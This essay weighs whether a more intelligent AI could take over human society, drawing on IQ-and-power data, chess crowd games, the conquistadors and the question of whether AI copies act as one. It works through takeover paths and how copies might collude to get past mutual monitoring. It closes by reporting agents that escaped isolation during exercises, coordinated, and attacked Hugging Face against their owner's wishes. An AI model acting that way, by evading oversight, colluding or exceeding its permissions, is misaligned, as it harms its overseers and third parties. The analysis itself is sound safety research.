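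Physicists' failure to rule shows only that the correlation between intelligence and power is well below 1, not that it is small or that intelligence is useless. One of Patel's readers made the same point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The argument's third line, that greater cognitive ability does not by itself bring domination, holds for humans, but it would hold in almost any world where luck, ambition and inheritance also matter.

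The model may also overestimate how intelligent the most powerful people are. It assumes that average intelligence rises with power in a straight line, but average intelligence would level off near the top if the Swedish plateau is real and applies to power as well as to pay.

### Replies to the argument

Many very intelligent people may not want power. A mathematician who never stands for office hasn't shown that she would lose. If this is the main reason so few geniuses are in government, it weakens the argument, because we can learn little from their absence about what intelligence can do for someone who seeks power. An AI that attempted a takeover would be comparable to the intelligent people who do seek power, who may be a minority.

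The Swedish evidence gives this reply only limited support. Of the men with better traits than the median large-firm chief executive, a third worked in corporate management, a career that can in principle lead to the top job. These managers outnumbered large-firm chief executives by more than a hundred to one. Adams and colleagues therefore doubted that preferences explain the gap, since the stress and publicity of the top job would have to put off a large share of the men already on that career path. Science Norway's report on the study presented the same researchers as more open to the idea that many of the smartest people don't think the pressure is worth the money.

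The evidence from politics is similar to that from business. Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians had earned substantially more than the general population before taking office, so people with good careers to lose were still entering politics. Preferences probably explain some of the gap between intelligence and power, but many able people seem to want to lead and don't get to.

Patel's contrast between physicists and presidents also leaves out social skill, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes. In the Swedish data, the score from an interview with a psychologist counted for 58 percent of the weight in predicting who became a chief executive, the cognitive score for 31 percent and height for 12 percent. Perhaps much of what the psychologists judged counts as intelligence in the broad sense. The interview and cognitive scores are not independent, since Dal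 Bó and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between them and the psychologist saw the written result before the interview.

This reply weakens the second premise because the most able people are now those who combine several kinds of ability, rather than the physicists. Such people are closer to power. The combination is rare in humans, but one reader of Patel's essay pointed out that an AI could in principle have both a great physicist's abstract understanding and Trump's intuitive social understanding.

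But the reply doesn't refute the premise. The 60,000 men outscored the median large-firm chief executive on all three traits combined, including the interview, so even with broad ability, most of them didn't hold the top jobs. The psychologists also scored some traits, such as emotional stability, that are closer to temperament than to thinking. And however good an AI is at persuasion, people would still have to give it authority, or it would have to find a way to do without them.

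Other critics can accept all of this about people and deny that it applies to machines. Their objections limit the reach of the argument without weakening what it shows about humans. If people differ in intelligence as little as Yudkowsky's diagram suggests, this affects what a weak correlation means. Suppose each unit of intelligence adds β units of power, intelligence has a standard deviation of σ in the population, and everything else that affects power has a standard deviation of τ. Then

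r = βσ / √(β²σ² + τ²).

The correlation r between intelligence and power can be small because intelligence does little for anyone (a small β), or because people have nearly the same amount of it (a small σ), even if it is very effective. The Swedish studies can't distinguish these cases because they measure intelligence in human standard deviations. Judging the value of intelligence from them might be like judging the value of height in basketball from players who are all within a centimetre of each other.

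A correlation measured within one species is also a poor guide to anything far outside it. In the toy model, with r = 0.3, an agent 21 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would have an expected power of 0.3 × 21 = 6.3, the same as the most powerful human. Taken literally, the model that explained why physicists don't rule the world also predicts that a sufficiently intelligent machine would. Nobody should believe this prediction, because it extends a straight line far beyond any person who has ever lived. The true curve might bend upwards if a large enough lead in intelligence opened routes to power that no human has had, or it might flatten if further intelligence ran into limits that thinking can't remove.

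People also share many advantages that an AI might lack. Chief executives and their less successful colleagues all have legal rights, bodies, and years of acquaintance with people who might trust them. If an AI started with none of these, the correlation between intelligence and power among people would overstate its prospects. The objection therefore applies equally to anyone who uses the success of clever people to predict that a clever machine will take over.

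These last objections don't refute Patel's point about authority, because it doesn't depend on the correlation. If power consists largely of other people's cooperation, an AI would need that cooperation too, unless it could replace the people. Copies of itself might do some of their work, and machines might do more. It might also obtain existing authority, for instance by running a firm whose employees follow instructions without much caring who or what wrote them.

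## Can one more intelligent agent overcome a whole society?

Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, and what happens to chimpanzees now depends mostly on humans. Introductions to AI risk often infer from this that a more intelligent machine would have the same kind of power over us. In 2022, Matthew Barnett objected that human power came mostly from culture rather than intelligence. Hunter-gatherers were far less powerful than people are today. Humans became powerful by gradually accumulating technology and knowledge, and by using language to coordinate, which other animals hardly do.

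An AI would arrive in a society that already has both advantages. Barnett therefore expected the first human-level AIs to start with a much smaller edge over people than people have over other animals. One human in the state of nature could not take over a band of chimpanzees, though more intelligent than any of them. He thought the first AI slightly smarter than a human would probably be unable to take over the world by itself for much the same reason.

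This conclusion covers only the first such machine, acting alone with a slight lead. Barnett did not think humans were safe forever. When someone pressed him, he guessed a 25 percent chance that humanity eventually loses out, because the values and culture of AIs could drift far from ours.

### Where human power comes from

People who make the claim about culture usually cite the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). A reader summarized it in the discussion of the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. According to the summary, chimpanzees have better working memory than people on some tests and react faster in some complex tasks, but people are better at learning by watching others and live in larger groups, so useful techniques accumulate over generations. Henrich's evidence includes European explorers who died in places where the local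 people knew how to live. He also describes isolated populations that shrank below a critical size and forgot how to make complex things such as boats, though presumably nobody in them had become less intelligent.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's work to AI, goes further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none", which is hard to accept. Chimpanzees raised by people don't learn physics, so human brains must be much better at absorbing culture, a difference the essay itself attributes to evolution. That ability is surely a large part of what we mean by intelligence. Henrich's evidence shows that a brain can do little without a culture, but not that the quality of the brain is unimportant once the culture is there.

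Vinding has a different reason for thinking that AI can't repeat the human leap. He describes two "zero-to-one" differences between us and chimpanzees: we have symbolic language, which lets us build up a science, and technology that each generation improves. Any further progress would be a matter of degree. For example, a machine could predict the motion of the planets slightly more accurately than we do, but nobody can again go from having no physics to having physics.

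Differences of degree can still decide a conflict, as when an army with machine guns fights one with muskets. We also can't rule out further steps of the zero-to-one kind, because we might not be able to identify what we lack, just as a chimpanzee could not have named language as the thing it lacked. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers this an open question and finds no good reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that such a divide exists between us and future AI.

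That essay also points out that the comparison provides little evidence. Chimpanzees are probably more intelligent than the leopards and lions they live alongside, but they don't rule these cats, which quite often kill them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that elephants have not won control over gnats. If intelligence reliably brought dominance, we should see more intelligent species dominating less intelligent ones throughout nature, but only humans dominate the rest. Intelligence may bring dominance only above some threshold, and humans are our only example of a species that has crossed it.

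Grace illustrates the importance of culture with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average 21st-century American, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but very little of that intelligence is his own. Geniuses in Bob's time live more or less like everyone else. Someone twice as clever as anyone else would not have technology twice as good, but would just be able to buy more of the technology everyone else buys.

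She thinks people often confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. If a machine is somewhat smarter than a person, we should compare its output with a person's. Expecting it to design better weapons than such a project overestimates its output by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

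How much this matters depends on the kind of work. Suppose N people have abilities a₁, a₂, …, a_N at some task. If their contributions add up, as in building factories, society can do

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N,

and a newcomer has to match the whole sum. But for a problem that only a sufficiently able mind can solve, society can do no better than its best member,

max(a₁, a₂, …, a_N),

so a newcomer who is slightly better than that one person has outdone everybody. Grace concedes this in a footnote about mathematics. If several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, the first machine to solve a 10 has beaten all of human society while only just beating the best human. A takeover would involve both kinds of work. A brilliant plan might need just one mind, but carrying it out would probably take a great many hands.

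### A newcomer who inherits the culture

The lone human among chimpanzees has no tools and nobody to learn from. An AI would be better off, because it could learn much of what humanity knows by reading. Grace's best guess is that AIs will draw on humanity's shared knowledge more easily than people do, and will also coordinate more easily. Some knowledge isn't written down, such as customs or the work that went into designing a factory, but an AI could pick up some of this the way people do, if society let it.

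This doesn't refute Barnett, since humans would have the same knowledge and the AI would gain no lead from it. It would need another advantage as large as the one language gave humans over other animals. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Barnett, suspected that AIs might have one, or several smaller ones that add up to it. They might think faster, add calculators and other programs directly to their thinking, or share weights across copies so that each learns from the others' experience. They might also use language better than we do, since skill with language comes in degrees.

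An AI would also have an advantage that a human among chimpanzees lacks, because it could talk to everyone it met. A human can't hire chimpanzees or persuade half the band to turn on the other half. Barnett rightly counts language among human society's defences, since it lets people organize against a threat. But an AI could also use language to recruit people, and if it were persuasive, it might get them to do what it couldn't do itself.

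Whether they would listen depends partly on the AI's position. As Grace notes, people may not give AIs rights or property, and an AI's owner may keep whatever the AI earns. An AI in that position could know everything Bob knows and still have less power than he does.

### Would specialists hold a generalist back?

Barnett also made an argument from economics. A large factory is more productive when each worker specializes, even though none understands the whole process. He expected the same to hold for AI, with many narrow systems trading services and no single system in command. In June 2023 he added that these considerations still seemed important to him but that he had presented a misleading picture.

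Some sceptics argue that to seize the world, an agent would have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, computer security, engineering and running large organizations. If these five abilities were independent in humans, the chance that someone is in the top 0.1 percent at all of them would be 0.001⁵, or one in a quadrillion, and there are only 8 billion people. The abilities are not independent, so the true chance is higher, but such people must still be extremely rare.

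Such machines might not be rare. People specialize partly because nobody can learn everything in one lifetime, and a machine that has read far more than any person is much less limited by this. General-purpose models have also tended to improve at many things together, as when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3. The sceptics answer that a child improves at everything between the ages of 10 and 20 and still becomes an adult who is outdone by specialists. The same may be true of AIs, but then the specialists that outdo a general AI would be other AIs, and people would depend on them for defence.

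The economics of trade doesn't settle the matter either. According to the principle of comparative advantage, which Barnett cited, two parties can both gain by specializing and trading even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence would therefore have a reason to trade with people, but we can't infer from the principle how much of the world each side would eventually own, or whether the stronger side would keep preferring trade to force.

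### Can a lead in intellect buy the rest?

Kokotajlo's main reply to Barnett was to stop using the word "intelligence" and ask what a takeover requires. He imagined a long list of measures of an agent. One is the intellectual component of takeover ability, meaning how good it is at the thinking a takeover involves. Others are its resources, its social status, and perhaps a few more that depend on how everyone else treats it. Together, these measures make up its overall ability to take over.

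Kokotajlo then claimed that takeover is like a tournament, and that it would be easy for AIs in the sense that one mildly superhuman in the intellectual component would plausibly start with enough of the other components to acquire more of them fairly quickly. It would also be able to stay out of trouble until it had enough to succeed. He saw no reason to think the intellectual component would be much harder to build than an AI that could greatly speed up economic growth. He admitted that he hadn't yet argued for much of this.

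This is a better description of the problem than the comparison with chimpanzees. It accepts Grace's point that power depends on much more than thinking, and moves the disagreement to whether thinking can be converted into everything else, and how fast. A simple calculation shows how much the speed matters. Suppose an agent starts with resources R and its opponents have W. If the agent's resources grow at a rate g per year and theirs at a rate h, both compounding continuously, it catches up after

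T = ln(W/R) / (g − h)

years. An agent that starts with a millionth of its opponents' resources needs about 138 years if its growth rate is 10 percentage points higher than theirs, and about 14 years if it is 100 points higher. Even a modest lead wins eventually if it compounds. But the formula assumes that the opponents never react, and a society that notices a rapidly growing rival can tax it, imprison it or switch it off. Most of the work in Kokotajlo's claim is therefore done by "stay out of trouble".

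Grace doubts that intelligence converts into control, even in principle. She distinguishes the idea that whoever already has more control will tend to gain a still greater share from the idea that whoever is more intelligent will tend to gain a greater share, even if the other party starts with more of everything else. Kokotajlo's argument needs the second idea, which Grace knows of no theoretical reason to believe. Among people, the conversion seems slow. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is useful but far too little to gain control of a country.

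### One player against a crowd

In a few chess games, one very strong player has faced a crowd. The best known took place in 1999, when Garry Kasparov played White against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

In 2025, Magnus Carlsen played about 143,000 members of the website Chess.com. They voted on every move, each side had 24 hours to reply, and Carlsen again had the white pieces, as LatestLY (2025) reported. The game was freestyle chess, in which the back-row pieces start in random positions, so neither side could rely on memorized openings. Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win easily, but after six and a half weeks the crowd forced a draw by repeating the position.

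Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, mentions three other games of this kind.

| Year | Player | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kasparov | More than 50,000 people | Kasparov won |
| 2002 | Carlsen, aged 11 | Users of a Norwegian website | Draw |
| 2014 | Carlsen | The Norwegian public | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion | About 70,000 people | Anand won |
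| 2025 | Carlsen | About 143,000 people | Draw |

The crowd won none of these games, so tens of thousands of ordinary players together are not tens of thousands of times as good as one of them. But they did hold the best player in the world to a draw.

Suppose each voter independently chooses between two moves and picks the better one with probability p. If p is 55 percent, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. If p is 45 percent, the majority will be right less than 0.1 percent of the time. Voting therefore removes careless errors very well, but on a hard move that most amateurs get wrong, it makes the error almost certain, and adding voters makes this worse. A crowd needs some other way to find the hard moves, and the voters in 2025 did not decide independently. According to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025), they had mentors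 to advise them, and Carlsen got a small edge that he could not exploit. He told TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*, that the crowd had played soundly without choosing the most enterprising moves. That approach can work for a side that only wants to avoid losing.

These games are a flawed model of one agent against a society because the crowd's 143,000 players had only 16 pieces, the same number as Carlsen. In a real conflict, having more people usually means having more workers, weapons and money, as well as more opinions about what to do.

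Games at odds are a closer comparison, because the stronger player starts with less. In 2016, the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and began each with a handicap, such as a missing pawn or several lost moves. It drew three games and won the fourth. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when the engine had to start without a knight. Engines designed for odds games have since done better from a knight down, especially when the games are fast. So superior skill can make up for a limited shortage of pieces, and the limit rises as engines improve. But no amount of skill lets a player win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

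We can't use chess to judge whether a superintelligence in a datacentre would be at a disadvantage equivalent to missing a pawn, a knight or everything but the king, because politics differs from chess in ways that help each side. Soldiers and employees, unlike chess pieces, can change sides, which would help a persuasive newcomer. But a society can change the rules during play, or stop the game by cutting off the power.

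Closed games also allow unlimited practice. *Limits to Learning* points out that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, surpassed centuries of human experience of Go in days because it could play against itself and every game gave it accurate data. Nobody has a simulator for taking over the world, so a machine would have to learn by trying it in the real world, and the author expects it to fail conspicuously before it succeeds. The essay asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or early access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most people would probably take the papers. The argument is good against a machine that works everything out from first principles, but it is weaker against one that has read about every coup, fraud and conquest in history.

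Finally, chess is a contest in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argued that most real conflicts are more like the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists use to explain why animals so often settle disputes without a serious fight. Two animals want something worth V. A hawk always fights and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two doves share the prize, and two hawks fight until one of them suffers an injury that costs C, where C is greater than V. The population is stable when hawks and doves do equally well. If a fraction p are hawks, this means

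p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

which gives p = V/C. Nothing in this result depends on how clever anyone is. In such games, a player can even gain by giving up the ability to think again, because a clever opponent will give way to someone who visibly can't back down. Perhaps a superintelligence would be better at making such commitments than we are. But people could use them too, for example by arranging for a datacentre to shut down automatically if anyone tampers with it.

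### The conquistadors

History has better examples than chess of a few people overcoming many. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo used such examples to argue against what he called a simple model of takeover. In this model, an AI starts in a laboratory with very little, so it needs godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. A common version of the argument cites China, which is far more capable than any individual and still can't take over the world.

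*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three early 16th-century campaigns in which Europeans won with tiny forces.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–1521 | From 1532 | 1506–1513 |
| Target | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
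| Europeans | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local support | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the end | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Allies gained from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | During the war | Before and during his arrival | No part in his success |
| Technology | Steel, horses, a few cannons | Steel, horses, guns | Better ships, but sometimes fewer cannons |

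Cortés landed in Mexico without the Spanish authorities' permission. He gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest, and took the emperor hostage. When the authorities sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán drove him out, killing many of his men. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and a huge allied army, and took the city. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor at a meeting, ruled through him for months, and then killed him.

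Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the Europeans' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them with his equipment and gone home. He attributes the rest to "strategic and diplomatic cunning", meaning that the Europeans knew whom to befriend, when to break a promise, and what they could get away with. This cunning came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for over a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

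In the talk, he described conquest as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. A conqueror offers a better rallying point than his rivals and beats them one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next. An audience member compared this to an epidemic. Once the conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer. This would explain how a small lead could have an enormous result, and it is Kokotajlo's best support for his claim that an agent can start with intellect and acquire everything else.

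### What historians would credit instead

Barnett objected that the main reason the American empires fell was Old World disease, to which indigenous Americans had no immunity, citing Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Pizarro exploited the civil war over the succession. By one estimate, smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. Africans had immunity to these diseases, and Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century.

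Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken the emperor and made his most important alliance. He added that if a small force can beat an opponent 10,000 times its size, and disease removes 90 percent of the opponent, the force has still beaten something 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this treated a society as a head count. He argued that when nine people in ten die, the chain of command collapses and there is hardly a civilization left to resist. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat limiting his essay's conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories.

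The timing supports Kokotajlo's argument in Mexico, at least for the first half of the war, but it supports Barnett's in Peru, since we can't know how Pizarro would have done against a united empire under an undisputed ruler. Afonso's success is a weaker precedent for takeover than the other two, because he captured ports and left most of the surrounding states in place.

Other objections concern technology. The military historian Bret Devereaux argues that armies in the Americas were thousands of years behind those of the Old World technologically, and that the decisive technologies were old ones, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations. A Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. He also considers Portuguese warships in the Indian Ocean practically unbeatable by local ones. If he is right, the conquerors' lead was much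 larger than Kokotajlo supposes. Kokotajlo answers that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times. This shows that the Spaniards were not invincible, but they could still have had a very large advantage.

It is also unclear whether the Spaniards were using their local allies or the allies were using them. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Spaniards made up around 1 percent of the attacking army. Critics of Kokotajlo's talk, drawing on *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, pointed out that the local peoples were often enemies looking for allies against one another. To the people of Tlaxcala, the city that supplied much of the army, 1,000 foreigners had joined their war against the Aztecs. After the war, the Spaniards left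 most local rulers in place, collected tribute through them, and took a very long time to gain direct control. But they did end up ruling, and they broke their treaties with their allies. An AI that entered human politics as a useful ally of one side could follow the same course.

Failures are harder to count than successes. When someone asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo estimated that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Most of them never met an empire, so their failures are weak evidence about the odds of beating one. He chose campaigns from the same region and period because three such victories close together are unlikely to be luck. But the three were not independent, since all had the same ships and weapons, and two were helped by the same diseases.

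### How much of this was intelligence?

As far as anyone can tell, superior intelligence contributed very little to the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that all the conquerors were exceptional commanders, because one small corner of Europe is unlikely to have produced so much innate talent. Pizarro was illiterate, and nobody in this debate claims that Spaniards could think better than Aztecs or Incas. The Spaniards had better weapons, more experience of first contact with foreign societies, immunity to smallpox, and enemies who were already divided.

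The conquests count against the simple model because they show that a small group doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else combined if it can turn people against each other. They also show that it doesn't need a great lead in intelligence, which makes them poor evidence that such a lead would be enough. To apply the example of Cortés to a superintelligence, Kokotajlo has to assume that intelligence could substitute for experience. This is plausible for judgement that people get from practice and a machine might get from reading. It is much less plausible that intelligence could substitute for horses or immunity, which Cortés had when he landed and could not have gained by thinking.

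These cases do not refute the argument from human variation, because the conquerors dominated without greater cognitive ability. They show only that a much smaller group can overcome a society.

They also had limits. One commenter on the talk estimated that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongols got to about 110 million and then split within a generation in a war of succession. If every conquest made the next one easier without limit, somebody should have conquered the whole world by now. Instead, distance, language and quarrels among the conquerors eventually limited them. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while they were still conquering Peru, and Cortés had to fight his own countrymen before he could finish conquering the Aztecs.

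## When do many copies of an AI count as one agent?

Pizarro's men fought each other over Peru because they were different people who wanted different things. An AI might avoid such quarrels if its followers were copies of itself. But copies don't always want the same thing either, so it is hard to say what counts as "a single AI".

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights, which determine how the model responds to input. A company can load this file onto many machines to run many instances of the model at once. Someone who asks whether a single superintelligence could take over the world might mean one instance or many instances together.

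| What "a single AI" might mean | Closest human comparison | What it needs in order to act as one |
|---|---|---|
| One running instance | A lone genius | Nothing more |
| All instances of one model | A country of identical geniuses | Compatible goals and a way to communicate |
| All systems of one owner | A company or an army | Obedience to the owner |
| Any AIs with a shared goal | A political movement or an alliance | Trust, and a goal that outlasts disagreements |

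The argument from human variation is stronger against a single instance of a model, which needs help from others just as a gifted person does, than against all the model's instances together. Physicists don't run the world, but no physicist has been able to make ten million copies of herself. The automated firms that Patel expects to win in the marketplace could be staffed by that many copies of one model.

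If we count all of one owner's systems as one agent, the comparison with a genius hardly applies, because an owner with an obedient workforce is more like a ruler. A conquest on the owner's orders also wouldn't count as an AI takeover. A group of AIs with a shared goal might not match any of these categories, because it could include some instances of a model and leave out others.

### What copying adds

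The three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence 5* help to show what an AI gains from having copies. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the other two, for example if a large group of ordinary minds designed a better one.

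Copying most directly produces the collective form, which is best at work that divides into parts. Suppose N copies can share a fraction p of a task, and one mind has to do the rest in order. The group will then finish

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as one copy. If p is 95 percent, even a million copies finish only about 20 times as fast. A single mind that ran 20 times faster would do as well without having to divide anything or hold any meetings. Grace therefore suspected that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could. Human groups also benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but copies of one model would probably have less of this variety.

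Science may be an example of how little extra minds can add. One of Grace's readers used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. He blamed poor organization, since nobody can read more than a tiny part of what other scientists publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Copies that shared what they learned might solve the reading problem, but they would still have only the harder discoveries left to make.

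### How many copies could one developer run?

Karnofsky's argument that human-level AI could defeat humanity depends on how many copies there would be. His 2022 calculation used a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation such an AI might need. He supposed that it would arrive around 2036, that training it would take C = 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take r = 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for

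C / r = 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 317 million years. It could equally run 317 million copies for one year each. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and rent hardware for more of themselves.

The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate for running, with the same training run, lowers the number to about 32 million copies. Karnofsky noted that using her central estimates throughout would raise it, because training would also take more computation. One reader asked what would happen if training had used up the developer's budget. Karnofsky replied that if people had funded a speculative project, someone would probably pay as much again once it had worked.

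A developer might also gain more by using some of the hardware to train a larger model than by running more copies of the old one. Software is free to copy, but every copy needs hardware to run on, as the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in an interview with Patel (*Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*). Karnofsky's figure is therefore closer to a maximum than to a forecast.

Leading developers keep many of the relevant figures secret, so outsiders can't redo the calculation with measured inputs. But Amodei gives a more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do remotely by computer. He expects the resources used to train it to be enough to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches the projected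 size of computing clusters by about 2027.

If "millions" means five million, Amodei's instances could do as much thinking as 50 to 500 million people. Karnofsky's 317 million falls within this range, although he assumed a date about nine years later. This is only rough support for Karnofsky's figure, since Amodei doesn't explain how he reached his numbers. The instances would also spend some time waiting for experiments, slower software or people.

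Amodei calls many copies of a powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To explain why this would worry him, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people who are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and think ten times as fast as we do. He thinks this country would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. But he also says that the copies could work independently on unrelated tasks, and that the geniuses could have a very wide range of motives. We therefore can't tell from the number of copies whether they would choose anything together.

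### Why copies might act as one

The simplest reason to expect copies to cooperate is that they have the same weights. If a model's goal is to bring about some outcome, regardless of which instance does it, every copy will have that goal. A copy could also make a good guess about another copy's plans by considering what it would do itself, whereas Cortés could not be sure what his lieutenants were planning. *Superintelligence 5* lists well-aligned goals and shared memories among the advantages of digital minds.

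Copies could also learn from each other much faster than people do. In the discussion of Barnett's objection about culture, one participant imagined that Britain's health service used a single AI doctor for all its patients. The doctor would gain about three centuries of experience every day, and every instance could benefit from it. The same participant expected AIs to trust each other more than people do, because they could read each other's source code. If all this is right, Good's remark about closely linked machines applies, and it hardly matters whether we call the copies one machine or several.

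### Why they might not

However, identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. A model's actions also depend on its context (its instructions and everything it has seen so far), so two copies with different contexts can act against each other. For example, one copy might bargain for a buyer and another for the seller. If the model has learned the goal of succeeding at whatever task it is given, these two copies have conflicting goals, because each aims to succeed at its own task.

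What one instance learns also usually stays in its own context unless the instance passes it on or the developer uses it in training. Another participant in the discussion of Barnett's objection noted that developers would probably have to work deliberately to let AIs share their mental states directly.

Reading another AI's code is not enough to establish trust. An AI would have to check that the code it had seen controlled the other AI, which might have good reason to deceive it. The code of a modern AI also reveals little about its goals, because those depend on billions of weights that nobody can yet reliably interpret. Perhaps a superintelligence could interpret them, but being a copy would not by itself give it that ability.

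Eric Drexler, an engineer who expects advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, argues that we shouldn't assume AI systems would collude against us, even if they were superintelligent. People could give the systems different training, knowledge and tasks, limit what they can tell each other, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work. A conspiracy would then last only if none of the members who could gain by exposing it did so.

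Suppose k systems know about a plot, and each would independently expose it with probability q. The plot stays secret with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If each of 500 systems independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing a plot, the plot has only about a 0.7 percent chance of staying secret. But if the 500 are copies in nearly the same situation, they may all make the same choice. In that case there is only one decision, and the plot has a 99 percent chance of staying secret. So Drexler's argument is good when the systems are different enough, but much weaker when a developer asks copies of one model to watch each other. Kokotajlo accepts that the right AI services could in theory help people control more dangerous agents, but doubts that anyone will build them in time.

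### A society of agents instead of one mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of a single superintelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents in constantly changing groups. Like Barnett, they credit earlier leaps to groups more than to individual minds. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

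Evans and colleagues also cite their own experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, in which they question and correct their reasoning from different points of view. By encouraging this kind of conversation, the researchers showed that it helps explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. They expect future agents to go further by splitting into copies, giving each copy part of a problem, and combining the results.

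According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a team of specialized models can outperform one generalist on complicated tasks, work on several parts at once, and keep going when one member fails. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) had already taken a society of interacting agents as its default scenario. It predicted that free agents would compete for computing resources, unlike the members of a tightly controlled society.

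But many agents can share one aim. An agent that splits into fifty copies and combines their results is still carrying out one plan, and a debate inside a reasoning model ends in one answer. Having many agents therefore offers little protection against takeover unless some of them would try to stop the others. Rivalry between developers might create this opposition. Evans and colleagues also propose creating it deliberately, by giving governments AI systems with distinct values to audit the AI systems of companies and other branches of government.

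### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated without anyone having planned it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and many of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, another research organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

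About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 percent of those 700 were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The group left out most of the agents OpenAI had launched, included more than one model, and acted against its owner's wishes, so it belongs in the last row of the table above.

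Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators, and made rules about who could veto a risky step. One coordinator, which had inherited notes from an earlier agent given the same exercise, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

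Being copies may have helped the agents cooperate. They often understood messages that seemed to leave out essential context, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them while working on a similar problem. Some agents also risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others, though many had little to lose because they had almost used up their budgets or believed the scoring system would disqualify them anyway.

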